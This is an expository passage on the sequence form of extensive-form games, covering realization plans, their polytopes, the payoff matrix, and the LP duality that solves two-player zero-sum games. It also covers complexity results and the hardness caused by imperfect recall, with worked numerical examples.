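These numbers are nonnegative, and the equation for *h* makes them add up to 1. At the remaining information sets, any probabilities will do. The resulting behavior strategy has exactly the weights we started with, because the product along a sequence collapses. For *RU* it is

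(*x*(*R*) / *x*(∅)) · (*x*(*RU*) / *x*(*R*)) = *x*(*RU*),

since *x*(∅) = 1. If a weight along the sequence is zero, then all later weights are zero too, because nonnegative numbers that add up to zero must all be zero. The product is also zero, since the first move to bring the weight down to zero has probability zero.

The player can turn this behavior strategy into a mixed strategy by drawing a move for every information set before the game, independently and with the given probabilities, and then following the resulting pure strategy. With perfect recall, no sequence contains two moves from the same information set. The chance of drawing every move in a sequence is therefore the product of their probabilities, which is the weight of the sequence.

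### From weights back to moves

To play according to a realization plan, a player does the same division as in this proof. In the plan above, player 1 plays *R* with probability 3/4, and after *R* he plays *U* with probability (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. The pure strategies that prescribe *U* have a total probability of 3/4, but this includes 1/4 for (*L*, *U*, *D*), under which he plays *L* and never reaches the point where he could play *U*.

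When the divisor is zero, the plan does not specify how the player would move. If player 1 always plays *L*, then *R*, *RU* and *RV* all have weight zero, and these weights don't show whether he would choose *U* or *V* after *R*. Von Stengel and colleagues regard this choice as irrelevant to the outcome, since his own play keeps him from ever facing it. Only a player's own moves can leave such a gap in his plan. If player 2 never bets in the three-card poker game, player 1's plan still specifies how he would respond to a bet, as long as player 1 sometimes checks.

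The sequence form gives a short proof of Kuhn's theorem, that a player with perfect recall can replace any mixed strategy with an equivalent behavior strategy. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probability of the chance moves on the path, the weight of player 1's sequence and the weight of player 2's sequence. Each player's strategy affects only the weight of that player's own sequence. Two strategies with the same realization plan therefore reach every leaf with the same probability, whatever the opponent does. Given a mixed strategy, we can compute its realization plan and divide its weights to get a behavior strategy with the same plan. *Game Theory Explorer*, a 2014 article on software for analyzing games, also notes that using the sequence form implies the theorem.

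The converse also holds, so the plan contains no superfluous detail. If two strategies give different weights to a sequence, they reach a node at the end of that sequence with different probabilities when the opponent makes every move that leads there.

In the bluffing game, the two mixed strategies that bet each card half the time have the same realization plan, with weight 1/2 for each nonempty sequence. In the worked example, the plan similarly discards the link between player 1's two parallel decisions. Every pure strategy in his mixed strategy that contains *C* also contains *U*, while the behavior strategy derived from it randomizes independently at each decision. No one can observe the difference, because chance never leads him to both decisions in the same play.

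### Few constraints, many corners

The realization plans of a player form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and a finite number of corners, or vertices. This polytope is known as a treeplex in work on iterative methods. Player 1's plan in the example has seven entries and must satisfy four equations, which leaves three free dimensions, so we can picture the polytope. The weights of *L*, *RU* and *RV* are nonnegative and add up to 1, so their possible values form a triangle. The weights of *C* and *D* are also nonnegative and add up to 1, so their possible values form a line segment. Player 1 can combine any point of the triangle with any point of the segment, so the polytope is a triangular prism.

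Each corner of the triangle stands for one way to play after *a* (*L*, *R* then *U*, or *R* then *V*), and the ends of the segment stand for *C* and *D*. The prism's six vertices are therefore player 1's reduced pure strategies, which specify *U* or *V* only after *R*.

In every game with perfect recall, the vertices of the polytope are exactly the plans made up entirely of zeros and ones. A vertex is a point of the polytope that is not an average of other points in it. Because all weights lie between 0 and 1, a plan of zeros and ones can only be an average of plans identical to it, so it is a vertex. Any other plan is an average of pure strategies' plans by the theorem above, so it is not a vertex. Two pure strategies give the same vertex exactly when the reduced normal form merges them.

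One can also start from the vertices, as *Polynomial-Time Linear-Swap Regret Minimization in Imperfect-Information Sequential Games* (2023) does. It defines the polytope as the set of all averages of the reduced pure strategies and then cites the theorem that a small set of constraints describes it. Farina (2021), in *Representation of strategies in tree-form decision spaces*, shows how to build it up from the player's last decisions, with two rules:

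1. Where the player learns something, combine every strategy for one branch with every strategy for each of the others. This is how the triangle and the segment make a prism.
2. Where the player makes a choice, take the polytopes that follow the different moves and form all averages of their points. The triangle arises in this way from the single point for *L* and the segment between *RU* and *RV*.

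The first rule multiplies the numbers of vertices, and the second adds them. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) gives a small example in which a player chooses between two moves. One move leads to one of two parallel decisions with two options each, and the other leads to a single decision with three options. The player therefore has 2 · 2 + 3 = 7 reduced pure strategies, and five equations describe all their mixtures.

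With so few decisions, the saving is small. But each additional parallel decision adds a few constraints while multiplying the number of vertices. In the bluffing game with 20 cards, player 1's polytope is a cube in 20 dimensions, one for the probability of betting with each card. A square has 4 vertices and 4 sides, and an ordinary cube has 8 vertices and 6 faces, but this cube has more than a million vertices and only 40 faces. The sequence form is much smaller than the normal form here because it describes the faces instead of listing the vertices.

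*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) extends this description to compute a more demanding kind of equilibrium. It keeps the same equations but further restricts the probabilities of the moves at each information set. At an information set with *m* moves, the permitted probabilities form a polytope with *m*! vertices, which is over 3.6 million for ten moves. Instead of listing the vertices, the method adds *m*² variables, or one hundred for ten moves, linked by linear constraints.

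### The payoff matrix

The payoff matrix *A* has a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's. To fill it in, start with zeros and go through the leaves one at a time. Each leaf has a sequence for player 1 and a sequence for player 2. Multiply the leaf's payoff by the probability of the chance moves on its path, and add the result to the entry for that pair of sequences. In the example, every payoff is multiplied by 1/4:

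| *A* | ∅ | *p* | *q* | *s* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 1.25 | | | | |
| *L* | 1.25 | | | | |
| *R* | | | | | |
| *RU* | | 2.5 | 5 | | |
| *RV* | | 3.75 | −1.25 | | |
| *C* | 2.5 | | | 5 | 12.5 |
| *D* | 5 | | | 7.5 | 3.75 |

The row for *R* is empty because no leaf comes directly after *R*. Many pairs of sequences can't occur together. For instance, *L* ends the game before player 2 can play *p*, so the entry for *L* and *p* is zero.

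In the bluffing game each leaf has its own entry, but in other games several leaves can share one. Suppose player 1 had to bet or check without looking at his card. He would have one move called "bet" instead of two, and the entry for "bet" and "call" would combine two leaves, one where he wins 2 with the ace and one where he loses 2 with the queen. The entry would be (1/2) · 2 + (1/2) · (−2) = 0.

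Player 1's expected payoff is *x*ᵀ*Ay*, the sum over all pairs of sequences of the pair's entry in *A* times the weight of his sequence times the weight of hers. Each term equals the payoff at a leaf times the probability of reaching it, or a sum of such products if several leaves share the entry. In a zero-sum game, player 2's expected payoff is −*x*ᵀ*Ay*. If the game is not zero-sum, a second matrix *B* records her payoffs in the same way.

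Take the plan from above, and let player 2 always choose *p* and *s*. Her sequences ∅, *p* and *s* have weight 1 and the others have weight 0, so player 1's expected payoff is

1.25 · 1 + 1.25 · (1/4) + 2.5 · (1/2) + 3.75 · (1/4) + (2.5 + 5) · (1/2) + (5 + 7.5) · (1/2) = 13.75.

The expected payoff is linear in each player's weights when the other player's plan is fixed. This removes the local maximum that behavior strategies created at *L* when player 2 made the opening move and always played *a* and then *q*. Player 1 can now shift weight directly from *L*, with a payoff of 5, to *RU*, with a payoff of 20, without playing *V*, so even a small shift raises his expected payoff.

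The average of the realization plans for *L* and *RU* gives each of the two sequences weight 1/2, and he expects 12.5, whereas he expected only 6.25 from the average of the corresponding behavior strategies. Averaging two plans is equivalent to tossing a coin before the game to decide which one to follow.

### How much smaller is it?

The normal form of the example has eight rows, one for each combination of *L* or *R*, *U* or *V*, and *C* or *D*. It has four columns, since player 2 chooses *p* or *q* and *s* or *t*.

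| Player 1's pure strategy | *p*, *s* | *p*, *t* | *q*, *s* | *q*, *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L*, *U*, *C* | 10 | 17.5 | 10 | 17.5 |
| *L*, *V*, *C* | 10 | 17.5 | 10 | 17.5 |
| *L*, *U*, *D* | 15 | 11.25 | 15 | 11.25 |
| *L*, *V*, *D* | 15 | 11.25 | 15 | 11.25 |
| *R*, *U*, *C* | 11.25 | 18.75 | 13.75 | 21.25 |
| *R*, *U*, *D* | 16.25 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 15 |
| *R*, *V*, *C* | 12.5 | 20 | 7.5 | 15 |
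| *R*, *V*, *D* | 17.5 | 13.75 | 12.5 | 8.75 |

All 32 entries of the normal form contain a number, and each combines four leaves, one for each chance move. The payoff of 5 after *d* is part of every entry. The sequence form has 35 entries, but only 12 are nonzero, and each leaf appears just once. Software for linear programs can store and process just the nonzero entries, so their number matters more than the dimensions of the matrix.

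If player 2 makes the opening move instead of chance, as in von Stengel's slides, she has 16 pure strategies, and the normal form grows to 8 by 16, or 128 entries. She has nine sequences, so *A* becomes a 7-by-9 matrix. It still has 12 nonzero entries because the tree still has 12 leaves.

In the three-card poker game, Farina counts 27 reduced strategies for player 1 and 64 for player 2, so even the reduced table has 1,728 entries. Each player has twelve moves and therefore thirteen sequences, counting the empty sequence ∅. Some versions leave out ∅ and put its weight of 1 directly into the equations, which leaves twelve. Each of the six possible deals leads to five leaves, so the payoff matrix has 30 nonzero entries.

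Farina also describes how a program can build the matrices:

1. For each information set, find the player's last move on the way there, if there is one.
2. Number each player's moves.
3. Write the equation for each information set, with 1 for each of its moves and −1 for the move found in the first step.
4. Go through the leaves and add each payoff, times its chance probability, to the entry for the two players' last moves.

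Perfect recall allows the program to track only the last move, because that move determines the rest of the sequence. The program never has to list a pure strategy. For the bluffing game with 20 cards, it produces a payoff matrix with 41 rows, three columns and 60 nonzero entries, whereas the normal form would have over two million entries.

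## Why does a zero-sum game become a single linear program?

The sequence form describes each player's strategies by linear constraints, but this alone does not make solving the game a linear program. The expected payoff *x*ᵀ*Ay* multiplies player 1's weights by player 2's, and a linear program cannot contain products of unknowns. Finding a min-max strategy also combines a minimization with a maximization, because player 2 minimizes the largest payoff that player 1 can achieve. Duality removes both obstacles by turning player 1's maximization into a minimization, which merges with player 2's.

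### Player 1's best response

Suppose player 2 has settled on a realization plan *y*. Then *Ay* is a list of known numbers, one for each of player 1's sequences. The number for a sequence adds up the payoffs at the leaves where player 1 has made exactly those moves, each multiplied by the probability that chance and player 2 make their moves on the path to the leaf. Player 1's best response solves this linear program:

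- maximize *x*ᵀ(*Ay*)
- subject to *Ex* = *e* and *x* ≥ 0.

In the worked example with twelve leaves, let player 2 always choose *p* and *s*. The entries of *Ay* are then:

| Sequence | ∅ | *L* | *R* | *RU* | *RV* | *C* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry of *Ay* | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 7.5 | 12.5 |

Player 1 does best by giving weight 1 to *R*, *RV* and *D*, which earns him 1.25 + 3.75 + 12.5 = 17.5. He earned 13.75 against the same opponent with the mixed strategy used to illustrate realization plans.

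Backward induction finds this answer in one pass through the tree, without a linear-programming solver. Writing the problem as a linear program is still useful because every linear program has a dual.

### Backward induction as a list of inequalities

The dual has one variable for each equation in *Ex* = *e*. In the example these are *u*₀ for the equation *x*(∅) = 1 and *u*(*LR*), *u*(*UV*) and *u*(*CD*) for player 1's three information sets. They may be negative. The dual is to

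- minimize *e*ᵀ*u*
- subject to *E*ᵀ*u* ≥ *Ay*.

Because *e* has a 1 at the top and zeros below, *e*ᵀ*u* is just *u*₀. Each of player 1's sequences contributes one inequality. Against *p* and *s*, after moving some terms to the right, the inequalities are:

| Sequence | Inequality |
|---|---|
| ∅ | *u*₀ ≥ 1.25 + *u*(*LR*) + *u*(*CD*) |
| *L* | *u*(*LR*) ≥ 1.25 |
| *R* | *u*(*LR*) ≥ *u*(*UV*) |
| *RU* | *u*(*UV*) ≥ 2.5 |
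| *RV* | *u*(*UV*) ≥ 3.75 |
| *C* | *u*(*CD*) ≥ 7.5 |
| *D* | *u*(*CD*) ≥ 12.5 |

Backward induction would start with the choice between *U* and *V* and take the larger of 2.5 and 3.75. The dual requires *u*(*UV*) to be at least as large as both numbers, so the smallest value it allows is their maximum, 3.75. The same reasoning gives *u*(*LR*) = 3.75, *u*(*CD*) = 12.5 and *u*₀ = 1.25 + 3.75 + 12.5 = 17.5.

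The general rule has the same form. For each move *c* at an information set *h*, the value of *h* must be at least the entry of *Ay* for the sequence ending in *c*, plus the values of all the player's information sets that can come next after *c*. We add these values because the player may face any of those sets, depending on what chance and the opponent do.

The values of player 1's information sets already include the probabilities of chance moves and of player 2's moves. In the bluffing game, if player 2 calls two-thirds of bets, player 1 expects 5/3 with an ace and −1 with a queen. He receives each card half the time, so the values of his two information sets are 5/6 and −1/2. They add up to 1/3, the value of the game.

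By weak duality, no feasible *u* can give less than the best-response payoff. For any *x* that meets player 1's constraints and any *u* that meets the dual constraints,

*x*ᵀ*Ay* ≤ *x*ᵀ*E*ᵀ*u* = *e*ᵀ*u*.

The inequality holds because the weights in *x* are nonnegative, and the equality holds because *Ex* = *e*. Backward induction produces an *x* and a *u* for which the two sides are equal, so both are optimal.

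The two sides are equal exactly when *x*ᵀ(*E*ᵀ*u* − *Ay*) = 0, a condition called complementary slackness. Both factors contain only nonnegative numbers, so a sequence can have positive weight only if its inequality holds with equality. Von Stengel points out that in the normal form, this is the rule that a mixed strategy is a best response only if every pure strategy in it is also a best response. In the sequence form, the rule applies to moves. In the example, player 1 may give weight to *RV* but not to *RU*, whose inequality has a gap of 1.25.

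### The step that needs opposed interests

So far, *y* has been fixed and we have not used player 2's payoffs, so both programs are valid in any two-player game with perfect recall.

In a zero-sum game, player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. If she uses *y* and he responds as well as he can, her loss is the best-response payoff, which is the smallest *u*₀ that the dual allows. She wants this number to be as small as possible. She therefore minimizes over *y* a quantity that is itself a minimum over *u*, and it makes no difference whether she minimizes in two stages or over both at once. The result is a single program in which *y* is also unknown:

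- minimize *e*ᵀ*u*
- subject to *E*ᵀ*u* − *Ay* ≥ 0, *Fy* = *f* and *y* ≥ 0.

All the constraints are still linear. The dual replaces player 1's weights *x* with the values of his information sets, so the product *x*ᵀ*Ay* no longer appears. The remaining term, *Ay*, multiplies player 2's unknown weights by known payoffs.

Only the step that merges the two minimizations requires the players' interests to be opposed. If player 2 had a separate payoff matrix *B*, the program would still find the strategy that holds player 1's payoff down the most, regardless of her own payoff. To pursue her own payoff *x*ᵀ*By*, she would have to know which best response *x* player 1 chooses. His weights would then become variables again and multiply hers. A leader faces the same difficulty when committing to a strategy in a general-sum game.

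### Player 1's plan from the same program

The merged program yields a strategy for player 2. Its dual yields one for player 1:

- maximize *f*ᵀ*v*
- subject to *F*ᵀ*v* − *A*ᵀ*x* ≤ 0, *Ex* = *e* and *x* ≥ 0.

In this program, the unknowns are player 1's realization plan *x* and a vector *v* with one value for each of player 2's information sets, plus *v*₀ for the start. Player 2 wants to keep the payoff low, so the value of each of her information sets can be at most what each of her moves there would give player 1. Maximization pushes each value up to the smallest of these amounts. The optimal *x* therefore maximizes player 1's payoff against player 2's best response, which makes it a max-min strategy.

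Farina derives this program directly from player 1's problem, a maximization over *x* of a minimum over *y*. He replaces the inner minimization with its dual, a maximization over *v*, and merges the two maximizations.

For any feasible solutions of the two programs,

*f*ᵀ*v* ≤ *x*ᵀ*Ay* ≤ *e*ᵀ*u*.

The left-hand number is a payoff that *x* guarantees player 1, the right-hand number is an upper bound that *y* places on his payoff, and his expected payoff lies between them. Both programs have feasible solutions, because any realization plan for one player can be combined with values for the other player computed by backward induction. By strong duality, the highest guarantee equals the lowest upper bound. When *x* and *y* are optimal, neither player can gain by switching, so *x* and *y* form a Nash equilibrium.

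Conversely, if *x* and *y* form an equilibrium, each is a best response to the other. Backward induction against *y* therefore gives values *u* with *e*ᵀ*u* = *x*ᵀ*Ay*, and backward induction against *x* gives values *v* with *f*ᵀ*v* = *x*ᵀ*Ay*. The guarantee and the limit are equal, so both solutions are optimal. The equilibria of the game are therefore exactly the pairs *x*, *y* that are optimal in the two programs.

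The proof requires only that linear equations and nonnegativity constraints describe the strategies, and does not use the tree itself. If *E* and *F* each consist of a single row of ones, the plans *x* and *y* are ordinary mixed strategies, and the programs become the ones used to solve the bluffing game from its payoff table.

### Solving the example

In the worked example, player 2 chooses two numbers, *y*(*p*) and *y*(*s*), because *y*(*q*) = 1 − *y*(*p*) and *y*(*t*) = 1 − *y*(*s*). The inequalities for player 1's last choices become:

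- *u*(*UV*) ≥ 5 − 2.5·*y*(*p*), from *RU*
- *u*(*UV*) ≥ −1.25 + 5·*y*(*p*), from *RV*
- *u*(*CD*) ≥ 15 − 7.5·*y*(*s*), from *C*
- *u*(*CD*) ≥ 8.75 + 3.75·*y*(*s*), from *D*.

In each pair, one bound falls and the other rises as player 2 increases the probability, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. The first pair is equal at *y*(*p*) = 5/6, which gives *u*(*UV*) = 35/12. The second is equal at *y*(*s*) = 5/9, which gives *u*(*CD*) = 65/6.

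Since 35/12 is more than the 1.25 that *L* would contribute, player 1 prefers *R*, and *u*(*LR*) is also 35/12. The value of the game is

*u*₀ = 5/4 + 35/12 + 65/6 = 15.

The term 5/4 comes from the leaf after chance's move *d*, where neither player has a decision. The values of the information sets *LR* and *CD* make up the rest. The value of *UV* does not appear separately, because *LR* already includes it.

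Complementary slackness now gives player 1's plan. The inequality for *L* has a gap of 35/12 − 5/4 = 5/3, so *L* has weight 0 and *R* has weight 1. Player 2 uses both *p* and *q*, so both must give player 1 the same payoff:

2.5·*x*(*RU*) + 3.75·*x*(*RV*) = 5·*x*(*RU*) − 1.25·*x*(*RV*).

This makes *x*(*RU*) twice as large as *x*(*RV*). The same condition for *s* and *t* makes *x*(*D*) twice as large as *x*(*C*). The complete solution is:

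| Player 1's sequence | *L* | *R* | *RU* | *RV* | *C* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

| Player 2's sequence | *p* | *q* | *s* | *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 5/6 | 1/6 | 5/9 | 4/9 |

Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel found the same weights for their 1994 version of the game, but its value is 13. That value results if chance picks *d* with probability 2/5 and each of its other moves with probability 1/5. The leaf after *d* then contributes 2 and the information sets contribute 7/3 and 26/3, for a total of 13. The strategies do not change, because *a*, *b* and *c* remain equally likely and neither player moves after *d*.

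The normal form confirms the solution with chance probabilities of 1/4. Player 1 can carry out his plan by mixing two pure strategies, (*R*, *U*, *D*) with probability 2/3 and (*R*, *V*, *C*) with probability 1/3. His expected payoff against each of player 2's pure strategies is:

| | *p*, *s* | *p*, *t* | *q*, *s* | *q*, *t* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*R*, *U*, *D*) | 16.25 | 12.5 | 18.75 | 15 |
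| (*R*, *V*, *C*) | 12.5 | 20 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Mixture | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

He therefore gets 15 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 can play (*p*, *s*) with probability 10/18, (*p*, *t*) with 5/18 and (*q*, *t*) with 3/18. Against this mixture, each of player 1's four strategies that begin with *R* earns 15. For example, (*R*, *U*, *C*) earns (10 · 11.25 + 5 · 18.75 + 3 · 21.25)/18 = 15. Every strategy with *L* earns 13⅓, which is less by 5/3, the gap in the inequality for *L*.

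### The theorem and its conditions

The result is that a linear program about as large as the game tree finds an equilibrium and the value, provided the game has two players, is zero-sum, has perfect recall, and comes as an explicit finite tree. Each condition has a specific role:

- With a third player, the payoff against player 1's plan would contain products of the other two players' weights, so his opponents' problem would not be linear.
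- Without opposed interests, the two minimizations do not merge.
- Perfect recall ensures that a single sequence leads to each information set, which the equations *Ex* = *e* and *Fy* = *f* require.
- The explicit tree matters because the program grows with the tree, not with the rules that generate it.

It is easy to count the unknowns and constraints. The merged program has one unknown for each of player 1's information sets, one more for *u*₀, and one for each of player 2's sequences. It has one inequality for each of player 1's sequences, one equation for each of player 2's information sets, and the equation *y*(∅) = 1. (The conditions *y* ≥ 0 are extra, but solvers treat them as simple bounds.)

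| Game | Unknowns | Inequalities and equations | Entries in the payoff table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 9 | 10 | 32 |
| Three-card poker | 20 | 20 | 1,728 (reduced) |
| Bluffing game with 20 cards | 24 | 43 | over 2 million |
| Nine alternating moves | 343 | 429 | over 2 billion (reduced) |

Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, so these games can be too. The optimal solutions of a linear program form a convex set, and so each player's optimal realization plans do as well. If two plans both guarantee player 1 the value of the game, any weighted average of them does too. A weighted average of two optimal behavior strategies need not be optimal.

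Second, if the payoffs and chance probabilities are rational, the linear program has a rational optimal solution. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible region, where it is the unique solution of a system of linear equations with rational coefficients. The number of digits in its fractions grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, so a computer can write down an exact equilibrium. This is not always possible with three players, because some such games with whole-number payoffs have only irrational equilibria.

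Von Stengel notes that one can also express linear programs as zero-sum games, so a fundamentally faster method for solving all such games would also solve linear programs faster.

### From linear size to running time

A linear program whose size is proportional to the game tree can still take much longer to solve than a single pass through the tree, depending on the algorithm.

The simplex method moves along the edges of the feasible region from corner to corner, improving the objective as it goes. It is usually fast, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed programs on which Dantzig's original version visits exponentially many corners. In 2001 Spielman and Teng offered an explanation for the gap between this worst case and the method's usual speed by showing that the expected running time is polynomial if one adds small random changes to the numbers in the program. This assumption is reasonable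 because real-world measurements are never exact. The polynomial was large, however, with a term raised to the power of 30, according to Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize* (2025).

In a result of November 24, 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that any two corners of a polytope are connected by a path whose length is polynomial in the polytope's dimension and its number of facets, the flat faces that bound it. The model constructed polytopes on which some pairs of corners are much farther apart. As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the traditional simplex method, which visits only exact corners, therefore cannot run in polynomial time on every linear program, no matter how it chooses its path.

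This matters little for games that anyone would solve. The smallest polytope in the construction has dimension 10 to the power 10¹⁹, so a game tree of comparable size could not be written down. Practical solvers also don't stay on exact corners, because they often shift the constraint bounds slightly. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such perturbations run in polynomial time.

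Interior-point methods, which Karmarkar made prominent in 1984, go through the middle of the feasible region instead of along its edges, and run in polynomial time even in the worst case. For a program with *n* variables, standard versions take a number of steps proportional to √*n* times the number of digits of accuracy, and solve a system of linear equations at each step. They only approach an optimum, but one can compute an exact solution from a point that is close enough.

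The theoretical bounds have come down further. In 2019 Cohen, Lee and Song showed how to solve a linear program in about the time needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices, again with a factor for the digits of accuracy. With the matrix multiplication methods known then, this was roughly *n* to the power 2.37. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of results by an unreleased OpenAI model, includes a proof from October 2026 that the exponent for matrix multiplication is at most 9/4. This does not by itself reduce the exponent for linear programming to 9/4, because the linear programming bound has a second term with an exponent of about 2.34. Such bounds are a poor guide to how long a solver takes on an actual game, because they allow for matrices full of nonzero numbers, while the matrices of the sequence form are mostly zeros.

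### Does the number of digits matter?

The ellipsoid and interior-point methods share a theoretical weakness, which is that the bound on the number of arithmetic operations rises with the number of digits in the payoffs and chance probabilities. Such methods are called weakly polynomial. Longer numbers unavoidably make each operation slower, but in a strongly polynomial algorithm the number of arithmetic operations and comparisons is bounded by a polynomial in the number of variables and constraints alone, and the memory required stays polynomial. Two game trees of the same shape would then have the same bound on operations, whether the payoffs are 1 and 2 or thousand-digit numbers.

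Megiddo, who later worked with Koller on game trees, introduced this idea in 1983 under the name "genuinely polynomial" and gave an algorithm for systems of inequalities with at most two variables each. In 1986 Tardos found a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programs whose constraint matrix contains only small whole numbers. The other numbers in the program can have any number of digits.

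Tardos's result already covers many card games. The matrices *E* and *F* contain only 0, 1 and −1. If all deals are equally likely and the stakes are small whole numbers, multiplying every payoff by the number of deals (six in three-card poker) makes the entries of *A* whole numbers of moderate size too. This rescales the payoffs but doesn't change the optimal strategies.

The general case remained open for another forty years. *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (October 2026) still listed it as an open question. Interior-point methods had not settled it because, as the paper recalls, no method that follows the usual path through the interior is strongly polynomial on certain families of linear programs that researchers had constructed.

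OpenAI settled the question on November 24, in the same release as the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes the result as a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. The algorithm is deterministic and answers the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of major open problems, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*. OpenAI also had the key claims checked in the proof-checking language Lean.

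The new algorithm, combined with the sequence form, solves every two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall. The number of arithmetic operations it needs is polynomial in the size of the game tree, regardless of how many digits the payoffs and chance probabilities have.

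## What goes wrong when a player forgets?

The equations of the sequence form rely on only one of a player's sequences leading to each of his information sets. If he forgets something, several sequences can lead to the same information set. The equations then no longer describe his strategies, and solving the game becomes NP-hard.

Forgetting causes problems in a guessing game where chance tosses a coin and only player 1 sees the result. He calls out "heads" or "tails", truthfully or not. He then forgets how the coin landed but remembers his call, and both players separately guess how it landed. Player 1 wins 1 if his guess is right and player 2's is wrong, and otherwise he loses 1. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this game with two teammates in place of the one forgetful player.

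### The missing equation

Consider the information set where player 1 has called heads. Two sequences lead to it: σ, in which he saw heads, and τ, in which he saw tails. He can now guess heads (*g*) or tails (*k*). We could try writing one equation for each sequence:

- *x*(σ*g*) + *x*(σ*k*) = *x*(σ)
- *x*(τ*g*) + *x*(τ*k*) = *x*(τ)

Every strategy satisfies both equations, but they also have solutions that are not strategies. For example, if *x*(σ), *x*(τ), *x*(σ*g*) and *x*(τ*k*) all equal 1, player 1 always calls heads and then always guesses correctly, which he could do only if he remembered the coin.

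We could exclude such solutions by requiring him to guess heads with the same probability after both sequences, so that *x*(σ*g*)/*x*(σ) = *x*(τ*g*)/*x*(τ). Multiplying out gives *x*(σ*g*)·*x*(τ) = *x*(τ*g*)·*x*(σ), which brings back the products of unknowns that the sequence form was designed to remove.

This condition also excludes legitimate mixed strategies. Suppose player 1 tosses a coin of his own before the game to choose between two plans. In the honest plan, he calls what he sees and guesses what he called. In the lying plan, he calls the opposite of what he sees and guesses the opposite of what he called. Then *x*(σ), *x*(τ) and *x*(σ*g*) are all 1/2, and *x*(τ*g*) is 0. The probability of guessing heads is therefore *x*(σ*g*)/*x*(σ) = 1 after σ and *x*(τ*g*)/*x*(τ) = 0 after τ, so no single probability fits the information set.

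### A plan can replace memory

This mixed strategy gives Player 1 an expected payoff of 0, which is more than any behavior strategy can guarantee. Player 1 always guesses right because he knows which plan he drew and so can interpret his own call. Player 2 doesn't know the plan, so she learns nothing from the call and guesses wrong half the time.

With a behavior strategy, he can infer no more from the call than she can. If the coin shows heads with probability *q* given the call, he can guarantee a win with probability *q*(1 − *q*) at best, which is at most 1/4. His guaranteed payoff is therefore at most 1/4 − 3/4 = −1/2.

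The game therefore has no equilibrium in behavior strategies. Whatever player 2 does, mixing the honest and lying plans earns player 1 exactly 0, so at least one of the two plans earns him 0 or more. She therefore cannot hold him below 0, but he cannot guarantee more than −1/2 with a behavior strategy. In an equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the most he can guarantee would equal the least she can hold him to. The minimax theorem does not apply because averaging two behavior strategies can produce a mixed strategy that no behavior strategy matches.

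Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen prove in *Finding Equilibria in Games of No Chance* that it is NP-hard even to decide whether a zero-sum game with forgetful players has an equilibrium in behavior strategies. According to *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025), it is also hard to check whether the payoffs in these games are concave, which would guarantee an equilibrium.

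### Turning a logic problem into a game

Koller and Megiddo proved in 1992 that solving games with imperfect recall is NP-hard, using a reduction from the satisfiability problem. That problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true".

In the corresponding game, player 2 picks a clause. Player 1 then gives a truth value for each of its three variables, one at a time. Each time, he knows which variable it is, but not the clause or his earlier answers. He wins 1 if his answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. Because he forgets, he has only one information set per variable, so each of his pure strategies gives a variable the same value in every clause and is therefore an assignment for the whole formula. If he knew the clause, he could call *x* true in one clause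 and false in another, and he would always win.

He can guarantee a payoff of 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. Randomizing doesn't help, because every plan he might draw must satisfy all the clauses. With *m* clauses, the tree has only 8*m* leaves, so a fast algorithm for such games would also solve the satisfiability problem quickly.

The problem remains hard without an opponent. Carminati and colleagues present a version in which chance picks a clause and one of its variables. One teammate sees only the variable and gives it a truth value. The other sees only the clause and names one of its variables. The team wins if the named variable is the one chance picked and its value satisfies the clause. The team's highest possible probability of winning is one-third of the largest fraction of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. It is NP-hard even to approximate that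 fraction beyond a certain accuracy, so the same is true of the team's best payoff.

If both players forget, the problem is probably harder still. Carminati and colleagues show that finding the max-min value in behavior strategies is then Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains questions of the form "is there an *x* that works against every *y*?" Even checking a given strategy for player 1 requires finding the best response of an opponent who also forgets, which is itself NP-hard.

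For mixed strategies, the problem is complete for Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. The proof uses the ellipsoid method, as Koller and Megiddo did for perfect recall, but it finds violated inequalities with an integer-programming solver instead of a pass through the tree.

### Forgetting whether one has already moved

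A player is absentminded if he can reach the same information set twice in one play. In a one-player game from Hansen and colleagues, the player chooses *L* or *R* three times and never knows whether he has chosen before. He loses 2 if he always chooses *L*, 1 if he always chooses *R*, and nothing otherwise. If he chooses *L* with probability *p* each time, his expected loss is 2*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³. Its minimum is about 0.34, at *p* = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

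His only pure strategies are to repeat *L* or to repeat *R*, so no mixture of them brings his loss below 1. Behavior strategies can therefore do better than mixed strategies here, the reverse of the guessing game. The best probability is also irrational even though all the payoffs are whole numbers, which cannot happen with the linear program for perfect recall.

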